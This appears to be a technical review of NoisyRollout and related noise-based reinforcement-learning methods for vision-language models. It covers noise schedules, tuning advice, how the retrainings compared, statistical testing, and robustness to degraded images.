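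The settings for Geometry3K still seem to work after some changes to the algorithm. When Liu and colleagues stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation, NoisyRollout scored 56.1% in-domain and 58.9% out-of-domain, compared with 51.3% and 57.0% for GRPO with the same change. With a higher upper clipping limit, NoisyRollout scored 53.9% and 59.6%, compared with 52.6% and 58.2% for GRPO.

### Why a little more noise can ruin training

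Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to images so distorted that the answers sampled from them almost never earn a reward. If all six clean answers to the triangle question are right and all six noisy ones are wrong, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The advantage formula then gives every clean answer +1 and every noisy answer −1.

In the earlier example with milder noise, three noisy answers were right, and training reinforced them along with the clean ones. Now the advantage depends only on which image an answer came from. The variant that subtracted 0.1 from every noisy reward created the same pattern and also diverged.

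This gets worse because the model writes its answer from the noisy image, but the update uses the original image. The heavier the noise, the less probable such an answer is given the original. When an update raises or lowers the probability *p* of a token, the effect on that token's raw score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it is about ten times as large for a token with a probability of 0.01 as for one with a probability of 0.9. Answers full of improbable tokens therefore cause large updates, and if those answers are nearly always wrong, the updates mostly suppress text that the model would rarely write from the original image.

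The scale of the noise steps may also make the fall look more sudden than it is. The table below gives the ratio of the noise's weight to the image's weight under three of the rules discussed earlier:

| Noise step | Step divided by 1,000 | S-shaped table up to 0.02 | The same table, divided by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 550 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

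Going from step 500 to 600 makes the noise about a fifth stronger relative to the image under the first rule, and more than twice as strong under the second. A run with a different noise function could therefore fail well below step 550 or still succeed at steps well above it.

### Lowering the noise during training

An annealing schedule sets the noise step for each training step. Let *n*₀ be the starting noise step, *t* the current training step and *T* the total number of training steps. NoisyRollout's standard schedule is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays high, drops quickly and then levels off:

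$$n_t=n_0\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(t-m)/T}}\right)$$

Here *m* is the training step at which the noise step has fallen to half its starting value, and λ controls how steep the drop is. For the 7-billion-parameter model on Geometry3K, *T* is 60, *m* is 40 and λ is 30.

Liu and colleagues compared this with a power rule and an exponential rule:

$$n_t=n_0\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)^{3}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n_t=n_0\times 0.98^{\,t/T}$$

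DVRP also uses a sigmoid, but centres it on the middle of training:

$$n_t=\frac{n_0}{1+e^{-10(0.5-t/T)}}$$

These are the resulting noise steps over 60 training steps, starting from 500:

| Training step | NoisyRollout's sigmoid | Power rule | Exponential rule as printed | Exponential rule with 0.98ᵗ | DVRP's sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 497 |
| 10 | 500 | 289 | 498 | 409 | 483 |
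| 20 | 500 | 148 | 497 | 334 | 421 |
| 30 | 497 | 62.5 | 495 | 273 | 250 |
| 40 | 250 | 18.5 | 493 | 223 | 79 |
| 50 | 3 | 2 | 492 | 182 | 17 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 490 | 149 | 3 |

Halfway through training, NoisyRollout's sigmoid schedule has barely begun to fall, while the power rule has fallen to one eighth of its starting value. The exponential rule, as printed, hardly changes the noise step. Its exponent *t*/*T* never exceeds 1, so the noise step can't fall below 98% of its starting value.

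The exponential formula is probably a misprint. As printed, it keeps the noise almost constant. A run with constant noise failed on Geometry3K, as described below, yet the exponential run scored 51.9% there. Using *t* as the exponent instead of *t*/*T* would produce a real decline, to 149 by the end. That is only a guess at the intended formula, so the code is worth checking before using this rule.

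The noise function also affects how quickly the noise fades. When the step falls from 500 to 250, the total β falls from 0.50 to 0.25 if the code divides the step by 1,000, but from 0.70 to 0.10 if it uses the S-shaped table, which rises to 0.02.

### How long the noise lasts

The settings for NoisyRollout's four main training runs suggest that Liu and colleagues timed the drop by the number of training steps, not by a fixed share of the run:

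| Model and training data | Starting noise step | Total training steps | Step at which noise has halved | Share of training before that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Geometry3K | 500 | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 7B, MMK12 | 450 | 120 | 40 | 33% |
| 32B, Geometry3K | 450 | 40 | 35 | 88% |
| 32B, MMK12 | 450 | 84 | 35 | 42% |

The noise lasts for about 35 to 40 training steps in every case, and the longer runs then continue with nearly clean images. On MMK12, the 7-billion-parameter model trains on nearly clean images for about 70 of its 120 steps. Stretching the Geometry3K schedule to fit a longer run would keep the noise heavy for twice as long as Liu and colleagues did. They haven't published a comparison of different halfway points, so the best duration is unknown.

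DVRP's formula depends only on the fraction of training completed, so its noise lasts longer in a longer run. This is less risky than it would be in NoisyRollout, because DVRP samples all its answers from the original image and uses the noisy copy only to measure a change in probabilities. Gao and colleagues describe the schedule as a curriculum, in which the model first learns to rely on broad structure under strong noise, then refines the details as the noise weakens. As the noisy copy approaches the original, the divergence between them approaches zero, and so does the penalty. DVRP therefore trains for robustness mainly in the first half of the run, while the masking ratio stays fixed. Its published tests vary the starting step but not the schedule, so they don't show whether annealing helps DVRP.

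### Scores with different schedules

Liu and colleagues compared the schedules on Geometry3K with the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Noise during training | Geometry3K | Five out-of-domain benchmarks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 52.0% | 57.2% | 56.3% |
| Constant | 43.9% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Power rule | 52.2% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Exponential rule | 51.9% | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| Sigmoid | 54.9% | 59.2% | 58.5% |

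(As noted earlier, the paper's tables give slightly different Geometry3K scores for plain GRPO.)

With constant noise, in-domain accuracy dropped sharply at around training step 45. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a growing mismatch between the answers generated from noisy images and the model. The drop may have come late because training makes the model more confident about what it reads in the original images, so answers based on misreadings become less and less probable given those images. Noise that was tolerable at step 10 may therefore be too strong by step 45. NoisyRollout's sigmoid schedule halves the noise by step 40, just before accuracy fell in the constant-noise run.

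Annealing helped most in-domain, where the sigmoid schedule scored 11 points higher than constant noise. Out-of-domain, its lead was 1.2 points, and the power and exponential schedules did no better than constant noise. As with the run from step 550, the out-of-domain average barely reflected the in-domain failure.

The sigmoid's lead over the other two schedules is probably real, because even the weakest of its four runs averaged 57.7% on the six benchmarks, compared with 57.1% for the power rule and 57.0% for the exponential one. Liu and colleagues credit the curve's slow-fast-slow shape, which allows plenty of exploration early on and a quick change to stable training later.

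The amount of noise could also explain the result. The noise step averages about 333 over the whole run with the sigmoid, but only 125 with the power rule. A fairer test would give both schedules the same average so that only their shapes differed. With *n*₀ at 500, lowering the power rule's exponent from 3 to 0.5 would raise its average to 333. Until someone runs that test, the sigmoid is the sensible default because it has the best scores, but its exact shape may not matter much.

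### Choosing the settings

Liu and colleagues' runs took about 1,100 seconds per step, so one 60-step run with the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 18 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Testing many combinations of strength and schedule this way takes a lot of compute, but much of the choice can be made by testing the untrained model. The following procedure combines the published results with the reasoning above, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

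1. **Set aside validation questions.** They should come from the training dataset and stay out of both training and the final benchmarks, so that tuning doesn't inflate the final scores.
2. **Test the untrained model at several noise steps.** Suppose it scores 40% with the original images and 12% with blank ones, then 36%, 30%, 22% and 13% with noise at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600. At 600 the image has become almost useless, so that start is too strong.
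3. **Choose a starting step that suits the method.** NoisyRollout benefits when some noisy answers fail, so 400 would be a reasonable start in this example, and 500 a bolder one. DVRP trains the model to keep its output, so the evidence should survive in nearly every image, and 300 would be safer.
4. **Choose a masking ratio.** Published results favour 0.6 for mathematics and 0.2 for medical images. For other subjects with small evidence, it is worth trying both. The weight of the bonus should stay low at first, because a higher ratio and a higher weight both increase the risk of collapse.
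5. **Print the schedule before training.** The first, middle and last noise steps are enough to reveal a formula that never lowers the noise. Saving a few noisy images from each point also shows what those numbers mean in the code.
6. **Change one setting at a time.** Increases of 50 noise steps are large enough near the limit, given what happened between 500 and 550.
7. **Repeat the best run and the plain GRPO baseline.** Three or four orderings of the data give some idea of the variation. In Liu and colleagues' repeats, the in-domain scores of identical settings differed by up to 1.2 points, so a smaller gain from one run means little.

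When two settings score about the same, the weaker one is better. On Geometry3K, starting from 400 instead of 500 lowered the in-domain score by 0.3 points, while starting from 550 lowered it by 15.3. Starting from 500 therefore leaves only a small margin, which an error in the noise function or a change of dataset could easily use up.

A short trial run can reveal noise that is too strong from the start, but it can't rule out a later failure. The constant-noise run looked healthy for most of its 60 steps. The first full run needs regular checkpoints so that a failure doesn't waste all the training before it.

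### Warning signs

The code should record the average reward separately for answers to clean images and answers to noisy ones. If the clean half averages 0.6 and the noisy half 0.02, the noise is hiding too much and the starting noise step should be lowered. If both halves average the same from the start, the noise may be too weak, or the questions may not need their images. A combined average hides these differences, and it also rises as the noise fades, even if the model learns nothing. For example, if the clean reward stays at 0.6 while the noisy reward climbs from 0.2 to 0.6, the combined average rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

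**Share of clipped tokens.** NoisyRollout samples answers to 512 questions at a time and uses them for four updates of 128 questions each. The model changes with every update, so by the fourth its token probabilities may differ considerably from those of the model that wrote the answers. If the share of clipped tokens rises steadily, the model is changing too quickly. The remedy in PAPO, where this share rose during the collapse, is a smaller bonus weight, while in NoisyRollout it is to use less noise or reduce it sooner.

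Rising entropy with the original image suggests that the model's answers are becoming incoherent, as they did when PAPO collapsed. A rise with the masked image alone is less worrying. Rising entropy may be a less useful warning sign for NoisyRollout, where a model could learn to guess while remaining confident.

**In-domain accuracy** is the most important check, because both of NoisyRollout's failures on Geometry3K showed up there while the out-of-domain averages stayed above plain GRPO's. It requires the original validation images, since accuracy on noisy ones changes with the schedule. Testing every five training steps would give 12 measurements in a 60-step run. If accuracy falls by more than its usual variation twice in a row, the best response is to return to the last good checkpoint and continue with less noise. Waiting for the schedule to fix the problem is risky, because the model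 that started from step 550 didn't recover its in-domain accuracy even though its run ended with almost no noise.

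## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

A model trained on geometry diagrams might improve only on those. Liu and colleagues therefore tested NoisyRollout on MathVerse, MathVision, MathVista, WeMath and HallusionBench, none of which supplied its training questions. Four of the five test mathematics, so "out-of-domain" mostly means new mathematics questions rather than new kinds of task. Other groups have since retrained models with the method or retested the trained model, with conflicting results.

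### The original results

These are averages over the five benchmarks:

| Model and training questions | Untrained | GRPO | NoisyRollout | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Geometry3K (2,100) | 53.3% | 57.2% | 59.2% | 2.0 |
| 7B, MMK12 (6,400) | 53.3% | 59.0% | 60.1% | 1.1 |
| 32B, Geometry3K (2,100) | 62.6% | 64.7% | 65.5% | 0.8 |
| 32B, MMK12 (6,400) | 62.6% | 64.9% | 65.8% | 0.9 |

NoisyRollout beat GRPO on 19 of the 20 individual scores behind this table and tied on the other. The gains are smaller for the 32-billion-parameter model, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen had already trained that model with reinforcement learning. The table fits this explanation, since GRPO alone also added less to the larger model (2.1 points on Geometry3K, compared with 3.9 for the smaller one).

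The first row shows the best of four pairs of runs. Liu and colleagues trained both methods with four seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run, here the order of the training data), and NoisyRollout's gains were 2.0, 1.3, 1.8 and 1.2 points. The mean, 1.6, is a fairer estimate than 2.0. The mean in-domain gain was 2.5 points, so about two thirds of the improvement carried over.

The gains carried over unevenly. Over the four seeds, they averaged between 1.9 and 2.1 points on four of the benchmarks, but only 0.2 on the competition problems in MathVision, where one noisy run scored 1.2 points below its GRPO counterpart.

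### Two retrainings

Jerge and colleagues retrained NoisyRollout in August 2026 as a comparison for their own method, keeping the original model, training set, 60 training steps and twelve answers per question. Image noise raised the out-of-domain average from 52.0% to 56.2%, twice the original gain, but WeMath alone rose by 15.2 points, from 49.1% to 64.3%. The other four benchmarks rose by an average of 1.4 points, close to the 1.5 in Liu and colleagues' four original pairs of runs, although most of the retraining's gain on these four came from MathVerse.

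In-domain accuracy fell by 0.8 points, from 52.9% to 52.1%, whereas the original study found a rise. Jerge and colleagues don't treat this as a real loss, because their two GRPO runs with different seeds were 1.6 points apart on that test.

Gao and colleagues had retrained the method in January 2026, also as a baseline, and found a gain at one model size but not the other:

| Benchmarks | 3B, GRPO | 3B, NoisyRollout | 7B, GRPO | 7B, NoisyRollout |
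|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six general | 51.9% | 54.9% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Four medical | 67.5% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| All ten | 58.2% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 65.1% |

The smaller model improved on all ten benchmarks, while the larger improved on three and got worse on seven. Only the six general benchmarks test transfer, because the medical questions come from the same four datasets as the medical training questions. On those six, the smaller model gained 3.0 points and the larger gained none. Wang and colleagues retrained the 3-billion-parameter model and also found a gain, of 2.7 points.

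### How the answers are scored

Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the final answer in each response, whereas both retrainings used fixed rules. If the correct option is "B. 13 cm", a judge model would accept either "B" or "13 cm", but a rule that looks for the letter would mark "13 cm" wrong.

This could explain much of the WeMath result. Jerge and colleagues' GRPO model scored 18.3 points lower on WeMath than Liu and colleagues' GRPO model, but their NoisyRollout model scored only 5.3 points lower than Liu and colleagues' version. On HallusionBench, where the answers are yes or no, the two GRPO scores were within half a point of each other. Jerge and colleagues say that their strict rules lower every method's scores equally, so comparisons within their paper still hold. But if GRPO left one model more inclined to write out values instead of letters, that model would lose more.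 Jerge and colleagues' GRPO model may also really have been worse at WeMath. Scoring the saved answers again with a judge model would settle the question without new training.

Scores for apparently the same public model, the 7-billion-parameter NoisyRollout trained on Geometry3K, show how much the evaluation affects results. Three 2026 papers used it as a baseline: *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, *CPPO*, and *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues).

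| Source of the scores | MathVista | MathVerse | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 53.2% | 69.6% |
| *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* | 72.9% | 58.8% | 64.4% |
| *CPPO* | 71.1% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 70.8% | 57.5% | 63.2% |

The MathVista scores are within 2.1 points of each other, but the WeMath scores span 25 points. Some of the spread comes from the questions, since the second row uses only subsets whose answers can be checked by rules. WeMath also has two official metrics. The strict one gives less credit to a model that solves a problem but fails its component steps. *VeriEvol* (2026) points out that some papers report only the loose one, and it had to rescore a rival model before comparing that model with its own. A WeMath score from one paper therefore can't serve as the baseline for another unless the metric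 and the scoring rules match.

The studies also used different decoding methods. Both Liu and colleagues and Jerge and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Gao and colleagues sampled eight answers per question at a temperature of 1.0 and averaged the results. If a method mainly makes a model more consistent, its gain would be larger under sampling and might not show up under greedy decoding.

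### Training data, group size and noise settings

Gao and colleagues found a gain at one model size and none at the other. They scored both models the same way, so scoring rules can't easily explain the difference. Their training differed from the original in several other respects.

For mathematics they trained on ViRL39K, which has about 39,000 questions on many subjects. Noise may add less when the training images are already varied. Liu and colleagues' results offer slight support for this, since their best gain on MMK12 was 1.6 points with 2,100 questions and 1.1 with 6,400. But after testing a range of dataset sizes, they conclude that the gains don't shrink as the data grows. The 3-billion-parameter model also gained 3.0 points on the larger collection, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

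Gao and colleagues list five answers per question in their settings, compared with twelve in the original NoisyRollout. Five answers can't be split evenly between clean and noisy, and they don't say how their NoisyRollout baseline divided them. Group size also affects how often noise could help, because a question gives no training signal when all its answers are right. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, all five clean answers are right in 33% of groups, but all twelve in only 7%. Smaller groups therefore leave more questions where noise could restore the signal, but they also contain fewer noisy answers to restore it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the out-of-domain gain was 1.5 points with eight answers, 2.0 with twelve and 1.4 with sixteen. Nobody has published such a test with five.

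The noise settings are another possible cause, but Gao and colleagues don't report them for their NoisyRollout baseline. If they copied Liu and colleagues' starting step of 500, that step may have produced a different amount of noise in their code, and the noise may have been too strong for the medical images.

Chance is a weaker explanation than it first seems. Judging by the variation among Liu and colleagues' four gains, a fifth pair of runs with the same settings should show a gain between 0.2 and 3.0 points, with 95% confidence. Gao and colleagues' gain of zero is just below that range, and Jerge and colleagues' gain of 4.2 points is well above it only when WeMath is included. But four pairs give only a rough idea of the variation, and gains may vary more when the training data differ.

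Comparisons of finished models are harder still to interpret. In Xiao and colleagues' table, NoisyRollout averages 60.2% over fourteen benchmarks and plain GRPO averages 64.8%, but the GRPO model trained on ViRL39K and the NoisyRollout model on 2,100 geometry problems. The largest gap is on MMK12's school questions, where NoisyRollout scores 47.7% and GRPO 74.5%. On Geometry3K, NoisyRollout leads by 10.5 points. Each model does better than the other on questions like the ones it trained on, so the table reflects the effect of the training data more than that of the noise.

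Even the ranking of methods depends on which benchmarks are used. PAPO's 7-billion-parameter model scores 4.1 points higher than NoisyRollout in Xiao and colleagues' average, but 0.9 points lower in *CPPO*'s seven-benchmark average.

### What a paired test shows

Jerge and colleagues' main statistical tool is McNemar's test, which suits two models that have answered the same questions. It ignores every question that both models got right or both got wrong. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the new model got right and *c* the number that only the old one got right. If the models were equally good, each of these *b* + *c* questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. When *b* is larger than *c*, the exact *p*-value is

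$$p=2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

which is the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the coin is fair.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often the models disagree as well as on the gain. Each row below describes a gain of 2 points on 1,000 questions:

| Only the new model right | Only the old model right | *p* |
|---|---|---|
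| 35 | 15 | 0.007 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.06 |
| 120 | 100 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the new model gets nearly all the questions right that the old one did, plus some others. In the last row, the two models differ on many questions, and the new one's slightly higher accuracy could easily be luck. Comparing only the models' accuracies would not show this difference between the rows.

However, the test treats the two trained models as fixed, so it measures whether these particular models differ, not whether the training methods do. Two of Liu and colleagues' NoisyRollout runs had out-of-domain averages of 59.2% and 58.4%, although they differed only in the order of the training data. Jerge and colleagues pool 10,038 questions. If two models differed by 0.8 points on that many questions and disagreed on 1,500 of them, the test would give a *p*-value of about 0.04, so two runs of the same method could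 appear significantly different. Adding questions makes this more likely because it reduces the random variation from testing but not from training.

The *p*-value for image noise on WeMath is below 10⁻³², so a lucky set of questions can't explain the gap. The gap could still come from the answer format, or from a GRPO run that happened to do badly on WeMath.

Pooling also gives large benchmarks more weight than they have in the average score, so the test and the average can disagree. The test assumes that questions are independent, but MathVerse includes several versions of the same problem. A model that solves one version will probably solve the others, so these results provide less evidence than results on unrelated problems would. The true *p*-values are therefore probably larger than the published ones.

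A comparison of methods has to treat each training run as one observation. Liu and colleagues' four gains have a mean of 1.6 points and a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 2.2. That is the best evidence that image noise improves on GRPO in their setup. Two pairs of runs are rarely enough. With the same standard deviation, the interval would extend 3.6 points either side of the mean, because two gains give a poor estimate of how much gains vary.

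A method may have an effect even when its result isn't statistically significant. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a text-only model on deliberately corrupted rewards. With 20% corruption, the average score was within one point of the score with uncorrupted rewards, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A similar interval around the zero gain that Gao and colleagues found would include the whole gain that Liu and colleagues reported.

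### Noise in the hidden states

Jerge and colleagues' own method adds noise to the model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute for each token. It samples half of each group's answers after changing the last layer's output *h* to

$$\tilde h=h+\sigma\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt d}\,\varepsilon$$

where *d* is the number of entries in *h*, ‖*h*‖ is its length and ε contains *d* independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The length of ε is close to √*d*, so the added noise is about σ times as long as *h*. With σ at 0.2, it is a fifth as long. In a vector of 3,584 entries, its length typically varies by only about 1% from one draw to the next.

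This makes the strength easier to reproduce than a noise step, whose meaning depends on the code. The same σ can still affect different models' behaviour differently. The noise fades on NoisyRollout's schedule, and the update uses the model without noise. The method needs about 50 lines of code and no second pass through the vision encoder.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the average recalculated without WeMath:

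| Training on Geometry3K | In-domain | WeMath | Five out-of-domain benchmarks | The same without WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.9% | 49.1% | 52.0% | 52.8% |
| Hidden-state noise, σ = 0.2 | 53.9% | 50.5% | 53.0% | 53.7% |
| Hidden-state noise, σ = 0.5 | 53.7% | 52.1% | 53.5% | 53.8% |
| Image noise | 52.1% | 64.3% | 56.2% | 54.1% |

Image noise has a large lead on the full average, but most of it comes from WeMath. Without that benchmark, the lead is 0.3 or 0.4 points, which is too small to rank the methods from one run of image noise. Hidden-state noise scores higher in-domain, but only by about as much as a change of seed can produce.

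With σ at 0.2, the out-of-domain gain was 1.0 points with the first seed and 0.7 with the second. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.09 for the second pair of runs alone, and 0.0003 when the questions from both pairs are pooled. Treating each pair as one observation gives a much less certain result, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 2.8. A third and fourth pair would reduce this uncertainty more than any number of extra questions.

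The results don't improve steadily with stronger noise. The averages for σ at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 were 53.0%, 52.4%, 50.7% and 53.5%. The dip at 0.4 comes entirely from WeMath, which fell to 40.2%. The other four benchmarks averaged 53.3% at that noise level, above plain GRPO. Jerge and colleagues attribute WeMath's swings to its sensitivity to changes in how the model samples answers during training. Answer format could also explain them.

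Hidden-state noise didn't improve the 3-billion-parameter model's out-of-domain average, which stayed at 45.0% (*p* = 0.81). WeMath rose by 2.5 points and MathVerse fell by 2.1, so these changes offset each other in the average. Jerge and colleagues suggest that the method only works above a certain model size, but they acknowledge that the cause may simply be that they copied σ from the larger model without tuning it. Gao and colleagues found the reverse pattern with image noise, with a clear gain at 3 billion parameters and none at 7 billion. Model size alone therefore doesn't predict whether adding noise to half the answers will help.

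On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer model that writes long chains of reasoning, hidden-state noise raised the average from 60.1% to 61.4%, with no real change in-domain. It helped in this run even though the model's long answers already vary a good deal, which could have made the noise redundant. There is no image-noise run on this model for comparison.

The method could in principle work for language models that don't process images, but Jerge and colleagues haven't tested it on one. It also can't teach a model to handle grainy images, because the training never includes any.

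### Beyond mathematics and beyond Qwen

Jerge and colleagues also ran their models on five tests less related to geometry: MMStar's general questions, science diagrams (AI2D), everyday photographs (RealWorldQA), charts (ChartQA) and the object questions in POPE. The averages were 75.4% for GRPO, 75.5% for image noise, and, for hidden-state noise, 75.3% at σ = 0.2 and 75.1% at σ = 0.5. The drop at σ = 0.5 was significant in the pooled test (*p* = 0.0007), though it comes from a single run. Image noise made no measurable difference, so its benefit, at least in this run, was limited to mathematics.

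That comparison omits the untrained model, which matters because reinforcement learning on geometry can damage other abilities. Zou and colleagues, who train on original and rotated images together, measured a general average of 71.8% for untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 67.8% after GRPO. Their method reached 72.3% with rotation and 70.4% when noise replaced rotation. The noise version beats GRPO by 2.6 points but is still below the untrained model, so the apparent gain on new tasks is partly a smaller loss. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the general average fell from 75.8% to 72.3% with GRPO but rose to 76.6% with rotated pairs.

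They also ran a control missing from their main comparison, in which they kept the original and rotated images in one group but removed the bonus for paired correct answers. The overall average rose by only 0.4 points over GRPO, and the mathematics average by less than 0.1. With the bonus, the overall average rose by 2.6 points. However, they chose the best of six bonus weights using these same benchmarks, and the other five gained 1.0 to 1.5 points, so the true effect of the bonus is probably smaller than it appears. The control result fits Liu and colleagues' finding that training on each answer with its own image added little.

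Gao, Jerge and Wang each retrained NoisyRollout on Qwen2.5-VL. The newer models in these studies, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, come from the same developer, so the results don't establish that image noise helps other model families. Jerge and colleagues are running their hidden-state method on other families, choosing σ separately for each. Before seeing any results, they recorded their predictions and what would count as evidence against them, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Tests of image noise would benefit from the same precaution.

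### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Train both methods on the same questions, for the same number of passes, with the same number of answers per question and the same KL setting. Train the baseline again instead of copying its scores.
2. Give both methods the same amount of tuning. If one gets five noise levels to choose from, the other should get five temperatures or learning rates, and the choice should use questions outside the final tests.
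3. Run a control that changes only the image. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) describes a method that trains on extra answers sampled from masked images. Replacing those images with clean ones lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average from 51.6% to 50.7%, so 0.9 points of its score depended on the masking and not on the extra answers.
4. Use at least four seeds for each method, paired so that both see the data in the same order. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points, four pairs give an interval of about 0.6 either side of the mean, just enough to detect a gain like the one at 32 billion parameters.
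5. Score all models with one program and state the exact metric, including strict or loose for WeMath. Then have a person or a judge model read 100 of the answers that the program marked wrong for each method. If the program rejected many more correct answers from one model than from the other, the scores aren't comparable.
6. Publish every benchmark separately, and recalculate the average without the one that changed most. If most of the gain disappears, find out why that benchmark moved before crediting the method.
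7. Use a paired test to compare two particular models, and the variation across seeds to compare two methods. Where questions are versions of one problem, count the problem once.
8. Include the untrained model and some tests far from the training data, such as charts and photographs after training on geometry.
9. Repeat the comparison on a model from another developer, tuning the noise again, since one failed run with borrowed settings can't distinguish a method that doesn't transfer from noise of the wrong strength.

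## Whether models become more robust to degraded images

The gains in the previous section come from ordinary, undamaged test images. Papers often call such gains robustness, but the word can mean three different things:

- **Accuracy on new benchmarks:** the model does well on clean images from sources it didn't train on.
- **Steadiness under damage:** its answers hold up when blur, noise, compression or an obstruction degrades the image.
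- **Resistance to attack:** its answers hold up when someone has chosen the change to make it fail.

A model that reads every clean triangle correctly may still misread grainy ones, and a model that reads heavily grainy ones correctly may still fail on an image altered by an adversarial attack, even if the image looks unchanged to a person.

Liu and colleagues suggest that correct answers from noisy images teach NoisyRollout models reasoning that suits harder visual conditions, but they test the models only on ordinary images. Their method doesn't guarantee robustness to noisy images. Every update pairs the answer with the original image, so training never directly raises the probability of a right answer given a noisy one. A variant that updated on the noisy image itself failed on benchmarks of ordinary images, but it might have done better on noisy ones.

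The comparisons by Jerge and colleagues also use ordinary images. DVRP, the method of Gao and colleagues, trains models to be steady under noise, but its main results are also scores on ordinary images. The noise scores described earlier come from untrained models. The NoisyRollout models are public, so testing them on noised benchmarks would require training only a matching GRPO model.

### Scores before and after training

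Most robustness tests follow ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark that applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to photographs at five strengths. Interpreting the results requires both the score on damaged images and the drop from the clean score. If training raises a model from 60% to 63% on clean images and from 50% to 53% on damaged ones, the model has improved but is no more robust, because the drop is still 10 points. The room for improvement may also be limited, since *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models already cope fairly well with many common kinds of damage, presumably because their training data contain so many damaged images.

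Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe the damage to an image before answering. They applied 16 kinds of damage, from lens blur and compression to scan lines and graffiti, at random strengths to the photographs in 10,000 training questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a chain of reasoning that names the damage and its strength, explains what it obscures, reasons about the scene as if the picture were intact, and gives the answer. They used a quarter of the examples for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for GRPO. The two GRPO rewards depend only on the description of the damage and the length of the response, not on whether the answer is correct.

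On R-Bench, a test of damaged images scored from 0 to 1, the model rose from 0.485 to 0.502. The researchers also damaged the images of three general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Clean | Full-strength damage | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB (multilingual visual questions) | Untrained | 80.60% | 74.50% | 6.10 |
| | Robust-R1 | 81.41% | 75.35% | 6.06 |
| MMStar | Untrained | 54.73% | 48.66% | 6.07 |
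| | Robust-R1 | 56.86% | 49.53% | 7.33 |
| RealWorldQA | Untrained | 65.22% | 60.65% | 4.57 |
| | Robust-R1 | 67.71% | 63.26% | 4.45 |

Robust-R1 scores higher on degraded images in all three benchmarks, but its scores on clean images rose by about as much or more. As a result, the drop from clean to degraded images hardly changed on two benchmarks and grew on MMStar. Tang and colleagues claim that Robust-R1 has a markedly smaller drop than every baseline, but their table contradicts this. Gemma3-4B, for example, lost only 1.9 points on MMMB.

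They also tuned a version on the damaged images without the reasoning chains. It scored 0.447 on R-Bench, lower than the untuned model. They conclude that explicit reasoning is essential. Most of the loss came from image captions and from multiple-choice questions about heavily damaged images, where accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. Scores on free-form answers hardly changed. Tuning on short answers may have made the captions worse, so this result doesn't show that training on damaged images is useless without the chains.

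Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, found a small but more consistent gain in robustness. Their method perturbs the vectors that the connecting network passes to the language model, rather than the image itself. By default it adds noise to 10% of them and masks another 2%. Extra loss terms train the model's middle layers to recover the vision encoder's clean features at those positions. The baseline used the same training data but no perturbation or extra losses.

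For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.8 points with clean images. At the highest damage strength, the gain was 2.9 points with noise, 2.7 with blur, 3.2 with weather effects and 3.2 with digital damage, so the drop from clean to damaged images shrank by about one point. The damage at test time differed from the perturbation used in training, so the model can't have gained by memorising one kind of perturbation.

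The trained model still had severe difficulty reading text in noisy images. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 36.5% under the strongest noise, while the baseline's fell from 81.8% to 34.1%. Training can teach a model to make better use of partly visible letters, but it can't recover text that the noise has completely obscured.

### Whether one kind of damage prepares a model for another

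Driving models offer a clearer test of transfer. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner that turns camera images into a path for the car, and scored the paths from 0 to 100. It trained one version on clean images only and another on equal shares of clean, blurred and darkened images.

The second version scored the same as the first on clean images, but its average drop under blur and darkness was 0.38 points rather than 2.20. Fu and colleagues then tested both versions on three kinds of damage that neither had trained on: motion blur, heavy compression and noise. In the one training run they compared, the second version's average drop was 0.61 points smaller, almost entirely because of motion blur. That implies an improvement of roughly 1.8 points on motion blur, which is related to the blur used in training, and almost none on compression or noise.

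The kind of damage used in training also mattered. A model trained with darkened images alone dropped 1.96 points more under ordinary blur than one trained with both darkened and blurred images. A model trained with blurred images alone stayed robust to both blur and darkness but lost 0.41 points on clean images.

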